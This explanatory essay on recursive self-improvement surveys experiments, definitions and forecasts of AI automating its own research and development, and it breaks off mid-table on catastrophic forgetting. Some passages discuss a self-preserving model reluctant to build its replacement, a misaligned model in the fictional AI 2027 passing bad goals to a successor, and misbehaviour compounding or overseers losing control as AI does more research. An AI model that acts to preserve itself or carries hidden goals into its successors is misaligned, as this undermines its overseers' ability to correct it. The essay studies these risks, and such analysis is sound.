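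Each experiment trains the small model for about five minutes, so one graphics chip can run about 12 an hour. The score is the number of bits per byte the model needs to encode text it has not trained on. To calculate it, the program adds up the pretraining error, −log₂ *p*, for every token and divides the total by the text's length in bytes. Dividing by bytes keeps the scores comparable if the agent changes how the model splits text into tokens. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, the program keeps a change if the score improves and otherwise restores the earlier code.

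Karpathy let the agent run for two days. According to Fortune (2026), it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. He then applied the 20 changes together to a larger model. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the agent had worked on a 12-layer model, and that its changes cut the time a 24-layer model needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The test on the larger model matters because changes that the agent had kept by luck would not carry over.

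In a second round, the time fell further, to 1.65 hours. Before that round, Karpathy had rewritten the instructions so that the agent would look for ideas in another public project that speeds up the training of similar models. A person therefore improved the agent between the rounds. Autoresearch automates several steps of the work, but the model it trains does not take over from the agent, and could not have, since a network of about GPT-2's quality can barely hold a conversation.

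AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, comes closer to making that connection. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. One of the programs was a kernel that Google used to train Gemini. A kernel is a small piece of code that performs a heavily used calculation on the chips. *Recursive self-improvement*, a blog post on agents that edit their own tools, reports that AlphaEvolve made this kernel 23% faster and calls a model that improves its own training code "the recursive loop in a single sentence".

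According to DeepMind, the faster kernel cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%. If the kernel ran at 1.23 times its old speed, it took about 19% less time, so a 1% total saving implies that it had accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. This made the next Gemini slightly cheaper to train, but did not alone make it a better researcher than the last one.

Anthropic gives every new Claude a similar task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

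Anthropic warns in a footnote to its post that the figure of 52 depends on how wasteful the starting code was, and that it should not be taken for a speed-up of real training. Code that a company has already optimised for years has far less room for improvement, as the 23% from AlphaEvolve suggests. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code. Within a year, the best Claude model went from slightly below the human benchmark to far above it on this one kind of task.

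In another Anthropic study, Claude agents had more freedom and designed all the experiments themselves. They tested whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

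### A-Evolve-Training

The most ambitious published experiment deals with post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers turn a general text predictor into a useful model. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) let agents post-train Nemotron, an open Nvidia model with 30 billion weights, for a public logic-puzzle competition. Karpathy's agent could fail hundreds of times because each attempt took minutes, but these training runs took so much longer that the agents had to choose a few good ones.

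People first built a working system for preparing data, training and testing. In each of four rounds, eight identical agents received fresh copies of it. One ran the original recipe to show how much scores varied by chance, while the other seven each tried a different kind of change. These seven edited code and data, launched training jobs and fixed what broke. Another agent summarised the results, and a "meta agent" wrote the search policy for the next round. Only that policy and a log of findings carried over. Shi and colleagues had first tried a team of specialised agents that built on one another's unfinished work, but errors accumulated until nobody could tell which change had helped.

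The human-built starting point scored 0.80 on the competition's public leaderboard. Over the four rounds, the score rose to 0.82, 0.84, 0.85 and then 0.86. The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries.

Shi and colleagues consider what happened in the third round more important than the final rank. The agents had found how to do much better on equation puzzles, their weakest area, and the internal test score jumped from 0.84 to 0.93, but the leaderboard score hardly changed. For the last round, the meta agent therefore stopped trying to raise the internal score and requested changes that might lower it but improve the leaderboard score. The internal score fell to 0.89, and the leaderboard score rose to its maximum. Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system changed what it accepted as evidence.

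That description slightly overstates what the meta agent did. It worked under rules it could not edit, which already required it to trust the leaderboard over the internal test and to watch the gap between the two. It did work out what to do about the gap, which is more than tuning a number. The headline result of 0.86 is also weaker because it comes from the leaderboard, which had guided every round of the search. An independent test might have given a lower figure. There was only one campaign, with one base model and one competition, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

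The paper proposes that any true RSI system must eventually be able to post-train a leading model end to end, and reports that its own system has done so once, in a narrow sense. The requirement is sensible but covers only the first part of the criterion. The 30-billion-parameter model learned to solve logic puzzles, but it never replaced the agents that had trained it, and every round started from the same human-built system. The same set-up has also run on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but there was no human result to compare with, so this shows only that the process works at those sizes.

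### OpenAI's models as trainers

Company announcements describe AI helping to develop real products, but give less detail than the experiments. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it called this coding model the first that had been "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI meant that its staff had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Engineers directed all of this work, so the claim is that the model was useful at several steps of its own development.

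In July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train Luna, a smaller and cheaper model in the same family. Sina's *OpenAI称GPT-5.6 Sol可化身研究员，后训练Luna AI模型* (2026), which relays an article from the technology site The Decoder, describes Sol as able to do this autonomously and reports that it scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on an aggregate index of recursive self-improvement. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI advertised that Sol's help had saved its researchers multiple weeks, but its 81-page system card, which covers the model's abilities and risks, does not mention the episode. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the work Sol did without knowing who chose the data, set the targets and corrected mistakes.

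Even if Sol had been fully autonomous, this would not have been recursive self-improvement, because Sol trained a weaker model, Luna, and there is no evidence that Luna will train Sol's replacement. The episode matters because Sol might be able to use the same skills to train a model stronger than itself. METR, which tested Sol before its release, concluded that Sol did not enable fully automated AI research.

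### Research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested what agents do when they have no score to improve. They found two teams of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made them public, so the answers could not be on the web or in the agent's training data. The agent received each paper's central question without hints about promising approaches. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

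One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is used on data unlike the data it was given. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They had six days, $3,000 of access to Anthropic's models, additional computing power for experiments and full web access.

The engineering went better than expected. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of 11 research collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. They got stuck only once, on a bug in their scaffold that people had to fix.

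The papers were poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The persona agent had set aside 42 hours for exploring approaches but settled on one after five hours. The other agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents left more than half their budget for model use unspent.

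Each agent could also consult an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments. A model may therefore be better at recognising bad research than at doing good research. Kirgis and colleagues caution that the reviewer saw only bad papers, so it may reject everything.

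The study is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own solutions in mind. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, so a quirk of one model or scaffold is less likely to explain them. They plan to test newer models. They say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research of this kind.

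In answer to that last question, Anthropic's post argues that great new ideas in AI arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, a model with little originality could still do most of the work. But the experts in the study found the agents' hypotheses similar to their own first approaches. The agents failed because they tested those hypotheses badly and gave up on them too early, not because they lacked original ideas. Incremental research requires the same judgement about testing and dropping ideas whenever an experiment fails and no score shows whether the idea or the experiment was at fault.

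### Which system is the "self"

In almost every example so far, one system works on another, so the term *self*-improvement needs explaining. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, a post on an internet forum, distinguishes two meanings. In "easy RSI", AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI systems. GPT-5 training GPT-6 from scratch would be an example. In "hard RSI", a model changes its own architecture but keeps exactly the same memories and goals. For example, GPT-5 would become a more efficient system without losing anything stored in its weights. According to the post, neural networks may be unable to do this.

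A reply in the same discussion suggests a route between the two, in which a developer adds new parameters that have no effect at first. Suppose a layer of the network passes on a result *x*. The developer adds a component *g* and makes the layer pass on

*x* + *a* · *g*(*x*), with *a* = 0

When *a* is zero, the larger network behaves exactly like the old one. Further training can move *a* away from zero so that the network uses the new component. The old behavior is guaranteed only at the moment of the change, because the same training may also alter the network's existing knowledge or goals.

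Real development often falls between the categories too. Luna already existed as a pretrained model when Sol worked on it. Earlier versions of GPT-5.3-Codex, which shared some of its training, helped produce it. In another reply in the discussion, a commenter asks how creating "a new version of itself" differs from creating a successor at all. The original poster answers that memories and goals survive, but they can survive to different degrees.

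In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler had already argued that AI technology as a whole could improve recursively without requiring any single system to modify itself or want to become more capable. He described AI development as a collection of tasks, such as designing architectures, producing data and testing results, that separate AI services could perform. Better services would speed up the development of still better ones. The companies' accounts are closer to this picture than to Yudkowsky's seed AI, since different copies and versions of a model write code, review it and grade the results.

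Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks the question about the self to cast doubt on the whole idea. He points out that recent progress comes largely from tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. Each improvement loop replaces some human judgement with an automatic signal, and the loop can only be as good as that signal. He also notes that a group of agents usually consists of many copies of one model. If nothing new enters from outside, he expects them to converge on the same ideas, like a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until there is only noise. He cites the study by Kirgis and colleagues as evidence.

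A-Evolve-Training partly supports Salvaggio. Its internal test misled the agents, and only the competition's leaderboard, which they did not control, revealed the mistake. But the agents then changed direction, so a loop of near-identical agents can correct itself if it has a reliable source of outside information. Salvaggio's argument applies most strongly to a completely closed system, and no AI company runs one, since their models constantly receive new data, test results and user feedback. His challenge is harder to answer for research that has no reliable, easily obtained signal, and there the rejected papers support him.

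Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, includes much more in the "self" that must improve. He said in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that a system cannot recursively self-improve unless it can also enhance its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Under this standard, a model that designs a far better successor but runs on chips from a human-run factory doesn't qualify. That seems too demanding as a definition, since better software can lead to still better software for some time on the same chips. But it is a reasonable point about limits, because a process that depends on factories can't outpace them indefinitely.

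### Whether identity matters

Suppose two companies each have an AI model, and the two models are equally good at AI research. One model rewrites itself overnight and becomes a 10% better researcher. The other spends the night training a separate model that is 10% better than itself, and its company then switches the old model off. If both companies can repeat this the next night, forecasts of their capabilities should be the same. Those forecasts depend on how good the next researcher is, how long each round takes and what it costs, not on whether the next researcher is the same system as the last.

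Identity can still affect a forecast indirectly. A model trained from scratch has to relearn what its predecessor knew, which takes months and a great deal of computing power. A model that could change its architecture and keep its knowledge would avoid most of this relearning, so rounds of hard RSI could be much shorter. Forecasters therefore have reason to ask how much knowledge carries over, which they can measure without deciding what makes two models the same.

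Identity matters more directly to questions about goals. The forum post argues that a model in easy RSI would face the same problem as people, because its successor might not share its goals. If the model's goals include its own survival, it might help people slow the race or make successors safe. Good's selfish machine might be unwilling to design its own replacement for a similar reason. The argument applies only to a model with stable goals that extend beyond its current task.

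The post also claims that hard RSI carries no danger of misalignment (goals that conflict with what people want), because the goals stay the same. One reply gives a counterexample from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the near future of AI, in which a model called Agent-4 is already misaligned when it creates Agent-5. Perfect preservation would then pass on the bad goals, so keeping the same goals is reassuring only if somebody has good reason to trust the original ones.

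Goals can also pass from one model to another without any shared identity. If model N writes the training data for model N+1 or scores its answers, N's tendencies can influence what N+1 learns, whether or not N intends this. Anthropic worries that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. To detect such drift, a developer has to give the old and new models the same behavioural tests and make sure that neither model controls the results.

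## How much human work may remain in the loop

People at the leading AI companies still do part of the work of developing each new model. Researchers who agree that RSI means AI developing its successor can disagree about whether it has begun, because they allow different amounts of human work.

An imaginary laboratory helps to compare positions on how much human work may remain. AI does 90% of its tasks, including nearly all the coding, data preparation and experiments. People do the other 10%, choosing the research goals and approving each large training run. Each model helps develop the next one, which is better at this work.

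### Definitions that leave room for people

The philosopher Toby Ord gives the loosest definition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He uses RSI "very inclusively", whether people still do almost all the work or AI does all of it. He includes AI that edits its own files and AI that builds a new system, whether the gains fizzle out or explode. The imaginary laboratory qualifies, and would still qualify if AI did only 5% of the tasks, provided that this help led to AI that could help more.

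A broad definition suits Ord's purpose of working out mathematically when RSI would lead to explosive growth, but it is less convenient for lawmakers. Ord lists several possible restrictions on RSI, such as monitoring, monthly limits on capability gains and bans on certain approaches. A ban on everything he calls RSI would stop most current work at the leading companies, so a law would have to specify which approach or degree of automation it covered.

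*From AGI to ASI* (2026) also defines RSI broadly, as AI facilitating its own research and development. Its definition does not require full autonomy, though the paper treats full autonomy as making an explosive transition more likely. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole research and development system, not an isolated AI agent. In this model, more capable AI makes later development more productive after a delay, and part of the potential gain may be lost. Human approval in the imaginary laboratory would lengthen the delay, and a poor choice of goals would waste some of the gain, but neither would break the loop.

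In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), recursive improvement can involve people, AI agents, automatic evaluators and computers together. *Autonomous* RSI is the stronger case, in which AI systems do much of the work of generating, evaluating and implementing successive improvements "with limited human direction". The paper adds that anyone who uses the term "autonomous" must specify how much people are involved and where. In the imaginary laboratory, AI does enough of the work, but the 10% that people do is all direction, so the laboratory probably doesn't qualify. A laboratory where people did 40% of the tasks, all of them routine, might come closer.

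### Bostrom's crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a threshold between these extremes in *Superintelligence* (2014). His "crossover" is the point after which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from others' work on it. He expressed the rate of improvement as optimisation power (design effort weighted by its quality) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). At the crossover, the system begins to supply more than half of the optimisation power. The rest includes contributions from outside the project, such as better chips or published research.

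Whether the imaginary laboratory has passed the crossover depends on how its tasks are weighted. If every task counts equally, AI supplies 90% of the laboratory's own effort. But if the choice of goals largely determines whether a year of experiments produces anything useful, people may still supply more than half of the effective effort. The credit is hard to divide because neither contribution would achieve much without the other.

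### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, avoids this difficulty in a post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI. She compares how fast a field would progress if all the people, or all the AI systems, were suddenly gone. Let *R*(both) be the rate of progress with people and AI together, *R*(AI) the rate with AI alone, and *R*(people) the rate with people alone. Her three milestones are then:

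- Adequacy: AI alone makes some progress, however slow, so *R*(AI) > 0.
- Parity: losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people, so *R*(AI) > *R*(people).
- Supremacy: losing the people would speed progress up, so *R*(AI) > *R*(both).

Cotra's example of a field below adequacy is farming. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers gave up their machines, and by 100% if nobody operated the machines. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. Chess is past supremacy. A person can still approve a chess program's moves, but this only adds cost and delay.

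In an earlier post, Cotra defined "full automation of AI R&D" as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. In the notation above, this means *R*(AI) > 0.75 × *R*(both). She calls the 25% figure "pretty arbitrary" and places this point somewhat beyond parity.

She also applies the three milestones separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything needed to make and run AI, including chips, factories and power plants. AI research could therefore reach supremacy while people still ran every chip factory. Peter Bentley's requirement that a self-improving system also improve its own hardware belongs with the production milestones.

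Cotra thinks today's agents are probably still below adequacy in AI research. She expects that if they replaced all the researchers, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She isn't certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing bad code might still advance the field a little over several years. Outsiders and companies could easily miss the moment when agents reach adequacy, since no company would hand its research to AI that could only just do it.

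Doris Xin, founder of the AI start-up Disarray, told TechCrunch that "given infinite compute and infinite time horizon, we are already there". This amounts to a claim of adequacy with unlimited resources. Even if true, it would not show that parity is close, because parity depends on speed.

### What 90% of the tasks leaves open

Suppose a project in the imaginary laboratory would take people 100 days without AI. They would spend 90 days on the tasks that AI now does and 10 days on choosing goals and approving training runs. AI does its part in 9 days instead of 90, so the project takes 19 days. The people's part, which was 10% of the original time, is now more than half of the total.

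AI working alone would take 9 + *x* days to complete the whole project, where *x* is the number of days it would need to do the people's part equally well. This includes any time it would lose by pursuing bad goals and starting again.

| Days AI needs for the people's part | Days for the project with AI alone | Furthest milestone reached |
|---|---|---|
| It never succeeds | It never finishes | None |
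| 200 | 209 | Adequacy |
| 50 | 59 | Parity |
| 15 | 24 | Cotra's "full automation" |
| 5 | 14 | Supremacy |

AI does 90% of the tasks in every row. It reaches parity if *x* is below 91 (since 9 + *x* must be less than 100), meets Cotra's 25% rule if *x* is below about 16, and reaches supremacy if *x* is below 10. Nobody can infer *x* from the share of tasks AI does, because *x* concerns the tasks AI does not do.

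The example also shows that AI could reach parity while still being much worse than people at choosing goals. It could take up to nine times as long as people do on their part of the work, because it saves so much time on the rest. But if it chose goals so poorly that no training run produced anything useful, it could do 90% or even 99% of the tasks and remain below adequacy.

Evidence from spring 2026 suggests that *x* was then large. TechCrunch quoted a report on Anthropic's Mythos Preview in which five of 18 engineers thought that a version with a better scaffold could soon substitute for a mid-level engineer. The weaknesses listed in the report included managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, taste and verification. People in the imaginary laboratory need similar abilities for their 10%. The survey was very small and recorded opinions, so it cannot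 give a value for *x*. Later models may also have improved in these areas.

A laboratory could reach supremacy without anyone noticing. In the last row of the table, people might still approve every run because the law or company policy required it, even though AI would have decided faster and just as well, so their presence would not show that the research needed them. The arithmetic also assumes that tasks happen one after another. Real researchers can approve one run while AI prepares several others, which reduces the delay they cause.

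### The five-level scale

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 preprint from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions, orders systems by the decisions they make. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, AI at the first level carries out improvement procedures that engineers have designed. It then begins to choose how to upgrade itself. At later levels, it also determines what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after deployment. At the fifth level, it persistently refines the methods used to improve AI, and the improvements have to outlast a single task and pass to successor systems.

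The imaginary laboratory could be at almost any of these levels. If engineers designed all the procedures and AI only carries them out, the laboratory is at the first level, however many tasks AI does. If AI also chooses the methods and looks for the data it lacks, the laboratory is at a higher level. It might reach the fifth level while people still set the goals, since that level concerns the methods of improvement. The strict test of recursion, which requires lasting changes to the improver, also allows people to stay involved.

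According to Live Science, the researchers acknowledge that such systems might need human supervision to ensure that successive changes bring meaningful gains. They add that the process would be pointless if developing and testing new models cost more than the improvements were worth.

The scale is useful for describing who decides what, but it combines two separate developments, learning from use after deployment and the research work of choosing and revising training methods. A fully automated laboratory could produce models that never changed after release, and it is unclear where it would fit on the scale. According to CNA, the preprint describes the path to progress as relatively clear in software engineering and much harder in robotics and scientific discovery. The preprint gives no timetable.

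### No humans needed

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) holds the strictest position. She told TechCrunch that AI companies are "just using AI for as much as they can", which differs from the classic definition of RSI, "that there are no humans needed". She compared current practice to programmers' move from machine code to assembly language and then to compiled languages. Each step took them further from the workings of the computer, but a person was still "running the show".

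This comparison is why a high share of automated work does not impress her. In January 2026, a lead programmer of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, estimated that the tool wrote "close to 100%" of his team's code. But compilers also produce nearly all the machine code that computers run, and nobody concludes that programming no longer needs people.

Anthropic uses a similarly strict definition, in which an AI system is capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a related standard that Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed in 2021. His PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) is one or more systems that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. The imaginary laboratory meets none of these standards as long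 as AI cannot choose the goals and approve the runs itself.

"Needed" is still ambiguous. TechCrunch describes a closed loop in which humans are no longer "necessary or even helpful", which are two different conditions. People stop being necessary at adequacy, when AI can make at least some progress alone, and stop being helpful at supremacy. If a group of agents took ten years to finish a project that people and AI could finish together in 19 days, it would meet the condition "no humans needed", but Toner surely means more than this.

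The strict definition may also not be the classic one. The machine Good described in 1962 needed people to educate it first, and he did not require that people be absent. An easier defense of the strict definition is that people's speed stops limiting the process only when AI can do all the work.

### A continuum or a threshold

Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that the Chinese preprint describes "a gradual handover of responsibility" and that there may never be an obvious last model built by humans. The numerical example supports her. If *x* falls from 17 to 16, the imaginary laboratory crosses Cotra's 25% line, but the time AI would need on its own falls by only one day, from 26 to 25. The laboratory's daily work would look the same, and a line at 20% or 30% would be just as reasonable.

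The argument for a threshold relies on Amdahl's law, a computer science rule about how much faster a system gets when only some of its parts speed up. If people keep a fraction *f* of the original work and do it at their old speed, the whole process can become at most 1/*f* times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. The limit is 10 times when people keep 10% of the work, 100 times when they keep 1%, and 1,000 times when they keep 0.1%, and it disappears when they keep none. Automating the last 1% could therefore increase speed more than automating the first 90%.

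Adequacy also marks a real change. Cotra points out that removing all people from any major sector of the economy has always cut its output by 100%. If the loss were only 99%, the sector would be producing something without human labour for the first time.

The argument for a threshold is weaker when the concern is oversight. Toner and colleagues expect that as AI does more of the research, people will understand less of it and have less time to respond. A laboratory where exhausted staff approve a hundred training runs a day has lost much of its control even though people still approve each run. Regulators who waited until people did no work at all would miss most of this loss of control. The threshold matters more for forecasting, because a forecaster who ignored the last few human tasks could overestimate the speed of progress many times over.

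### The split at the CSET workshop

In July 2025, CSET invited researchers, policy experts and forecasters from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to a closed day-and-a-half workshop. Toner and colleagues published the findings in January 2026. Participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, while the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier.

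The participants often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation proceeds. The report describes four possibilities, which would have very different consequences for the imaginary laboratory:

- In the explosion model, better AI soon takes over the remaining 10%. The productivity boost might begin at 20% and grow to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times the human rate.
- In the fizzle model, automation also continues, but research yields too little to keep the improvement going, and capabilities level off.
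- In the Amdahl's law model, AI never learns to do the remaining 10%, so people continue to limit the pace.
- In the expanding pie model, further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

Under the fizzle model, removing people does not guarantee an explosion. A laboratory could satisfy Toner's definition and still make slow progress because good ideas had become too hard to find or test. Under the expanding pie model, the figure of 90% depends on which tasks are counted. AI might do 90% of the tasks that researchers had two years ago but only half of those they have today, because the researchers have moved on to new problems. Progress could be fast even while people still do the other half.

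According to DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic considers the most likely of its published scenarios to be that AI continues to speed up software engineering while people keep control of model research and development. That scenario is compatible with either of the last two models.

Toner and colleagues concluded that new evidence might not settle the dispute. For example, the AI models of the time had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. Those expecting slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools that companies would soon fix. Similarly, if the share of automated tasks rises, that might lead to further automation, or AI might just be finishing the tasks that are easiest to specify and check.

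The report nevertheless recommends collecting better evidence. Companies could record how often people review or correct AI's work, and what fraction of improvements would merit naming AI as first author. They could also record whether automation keeps creating new kinds of human work. If it does, that would support the expanding pie model.

The report sorts research tasks into levels for benchmarking, rising from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy and leadership. It reported no known benchmarks for the top two levels in January 2026. Choosing goals, one of the two jobs that people keep in the imaginary laboratory, belongs at the top level, so researchers had no standard way to estimate much of *x*. Anthropic's later comparison of Claude's suggestions with researchers' choices tests a small part of this judgement. Despite their differences, the workshop's participants broadly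 agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that governments and companies should prepare for it now.

### Keeping people in the loop deliberately

Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, accept in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that full self-improvement has no human in the loop, but they consider it the wrong goal. They want developers to aim for "co-improvement", in which people and AI do research together and each makes the other better at it. This would still be RSI by Ord's definition, but not by Toner's as long as the people's contribution remained necessary.

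Some existing systems depend on human direction. ASI-Evolve, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, proposes changes to AI models and their training, runs experiments and uses the results to plan the next ones. According to New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*, Xu Weixian, one of its developers, said that people always supply the initial purpose and core ideas, and called ASI-Evolve a collaborative system. Weston and Foerster want a closer partnership, in which people and AI would jointly identify problems, design benchmarks and experiments, and analyse errors. People would also gain knowledge and skill from the work.

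Weston and Foerster argue that having people and AI do research together would be both faster and safer than removing people. Past breakthroughs usually combined new data with a new method, as when the image collection ImageNet and the neural network AlexNet transformed computer vision. Human researchers needed much effort and many failed attempts to find such combinations. Since people and AI are currently good at different things, Weston and Foerster expect the two together to find the next ones sooner. They also point out that AI became much better at coding when companies trained it specifically for it. Companies could do the same for research collaboration by building benchmarks and training data.

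Weston and Foerster argue that it is safer for people to take part in every step because they have more opportunities to notice problems and change direction. A fully autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, such as "solving AI" without regard to what people need. They note that even advocates of AI that learns autonomously from its own experience admit that such learning gives people fewer opportunities to intervene.

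The argument that a mixed team is faster than AI alone is plausible for now, but it will eventually stop holding. Weston and Foerster's position paper includes no experiment that compares the two approaches. In the numerical example, the mixed team is faster only while AI would need more than 10 days to do the people's part. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, and they expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. Once AI research reaches supremacy, keeping people in the loop slows it down, and safety is the only reason left to do so. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push developers to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the effects, so a company that kept people in the loop for safety would risk falling behind rivals that did not.

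## A deployed model that keeps learning

A language model's weights are usually frozen after release, so it learns nothing lasting from its users. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives the example of a user praising the model's work, which has no lasting effect on the model. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form lasting new ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also said in 2026 that current systems lack continual learning.

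Under the second criterion, RSI would begin when a released model keeps learning without losing what it has learned or its earlier abilities. A model would not qualify if it learned a user's preferences but lost them a week later, or if it learned Portuguese law but got worse at arithmetic.

Freezing the weights has advantages too. As Transformer points out, bad actors could easily teach a model to be racist if it learned from every user's feedback. Freezing also means people use the same model the company tested.

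### Agents that never stop learning

The most careful definition of continual learning comes from *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023), which applies the term to problems in which the best agents never stop learning. Reinforcement learning researchers usually treat learning as a search for a solution, so a program that has mastered Go can stop learning.

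They define an agent λ as a rule that takes the history *h* of everything the agent has done and observed, and gives a probability for each possible next action. They then choose a set of simpler agents, called the basis, which contains the behaviours that the agent could settle on. For a neural network, the basis might contain every possible setting of the weights. A learning rule σ, such as gradient descent, selects one member of the basis after each history, and the agent acts as that member would:

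λ(*h*) = σ(*h*)(*h*)

The agent has stopped learning if, after some history *h*, it behaves like one member λ_B of the basis forever. This means that for every possible continuation *h*′,

λ(*hh*′) = λ_B(*hh*′)

A continual learning agent never reaches such a point, whatever happens to it. A problem belongs to continual reinforcement learning if the best agents the designer could build are all continual learning agents.

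Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated grid that has ten versions, each with its own walls and rewards. The version has a 0.1% chance of changing at each step, and the agent cannot see which one is active. They compared two agents that estimate the value of each action and correct the estimates after each reward. One agent kept the relative size of its corrections constant, while the other gradually reduced it to zero. Over 250 runs, the agent that kept correcting its estimates earned more reward on average, a result Abel and colleagues call unsurprising.

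The experiment also shows that an agent can meet the definition while retaining little of what it learns. The successful agent has only one set of estimates, so learning a new version of the grid overwrites what it knew about the last one. If the old version returns, the agent has to learn it again. Users of a language model would also want it to remember what it had learned. The definition doesn't require useful learning either, since even an agent that alternates forever between two fixed behaviours meets it.

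Whether an agent qualifies also depends on the choice of basis. If the basis contains all possible weight settings, a chatbot with frozen weights has settled on one of them and is not a continual learner. But if the basis contains only behaviours that ignore earlier messages, the same chatbot may keep switching among them as its conversations change, and would count as one. Abel and colleagues accept this consequence. They suspect that any definition of continual learning needs such a reference point, and they argue that the choice is not arbitrary in practice because computing resources and the network's design constrain it. People who complain that today's models do not learn continually are talking about the weights.

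### Yang's three properties

Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a doctoral dissertation at Stanford University, sets a more demanding standard. In Yang's one-sentence version, a continually self-improving AI can improve itself better than its human creators can improve it. The full definition covers systems that store their knowledge in neural-network weights and that begin with an expensive pretraining phase. Such a system must have three properties:

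- After pretraining, it keeps acquiring new knowledge in its weights without catastrophically forgetting what it could already do.
- It generates its own training signal, and learning from that signal brings gains beyond what existing human-made signals provide.
- It decides for itself which learning algorithm to use.

The property about new knowledge is close to the ordinary meaning of continual learning, except that it excludes anything a system writes down outside its weights. A model could have this property even if people chose all its data and algorithms. The property about algorithms comes closest to the strict test of recursion, because a system with it can change how it learns.

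Yang investigated the properties in separate projects. The project on new knowledge aimed to teach a model the contents of 265 articles and books. Training directly on so little text works poorly, so Yang had GPT-4 write up to 455 million tokens about the connections between the people, places and ideas in the collection. The more of this text the first model trained on, the better it answered questions about the collection. Yang also mixed in some of the original pretraining data to prevent forgetting. GPT-4 was far more capable than the model being trained, so this was partly a transfer of knowledge from a stronger model to a weaker one.

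Yang ruled out using stronger models as teachers in the project on self-generated training signals. A model learned to write new documents based on those in a fixed collection, and a model with 6 billion weights then trained on the original and new documents. This raised question-answering accuracy by about 58% as much as training on 20 times as much original text would have. The project on algorithms used AI to propose research ideas and an automatic system to implement and test them. None of this work involved a released model learning from its own use, and Yang describes the thesis as a small step.

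### Why new learning damages old abilities

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new destroys what it learned earlier. This happens because the network uses the same weights for many purposes.

A tiny network with two weights, *u* and *v*, is enough to show the effect. It multiplies its first input by *u* and its second by *v*, then adds the results. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 2. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct output is 0. Both weights start at zero.

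| Training | *u* | *v* | Output on A (correct: 2) | Output on B (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
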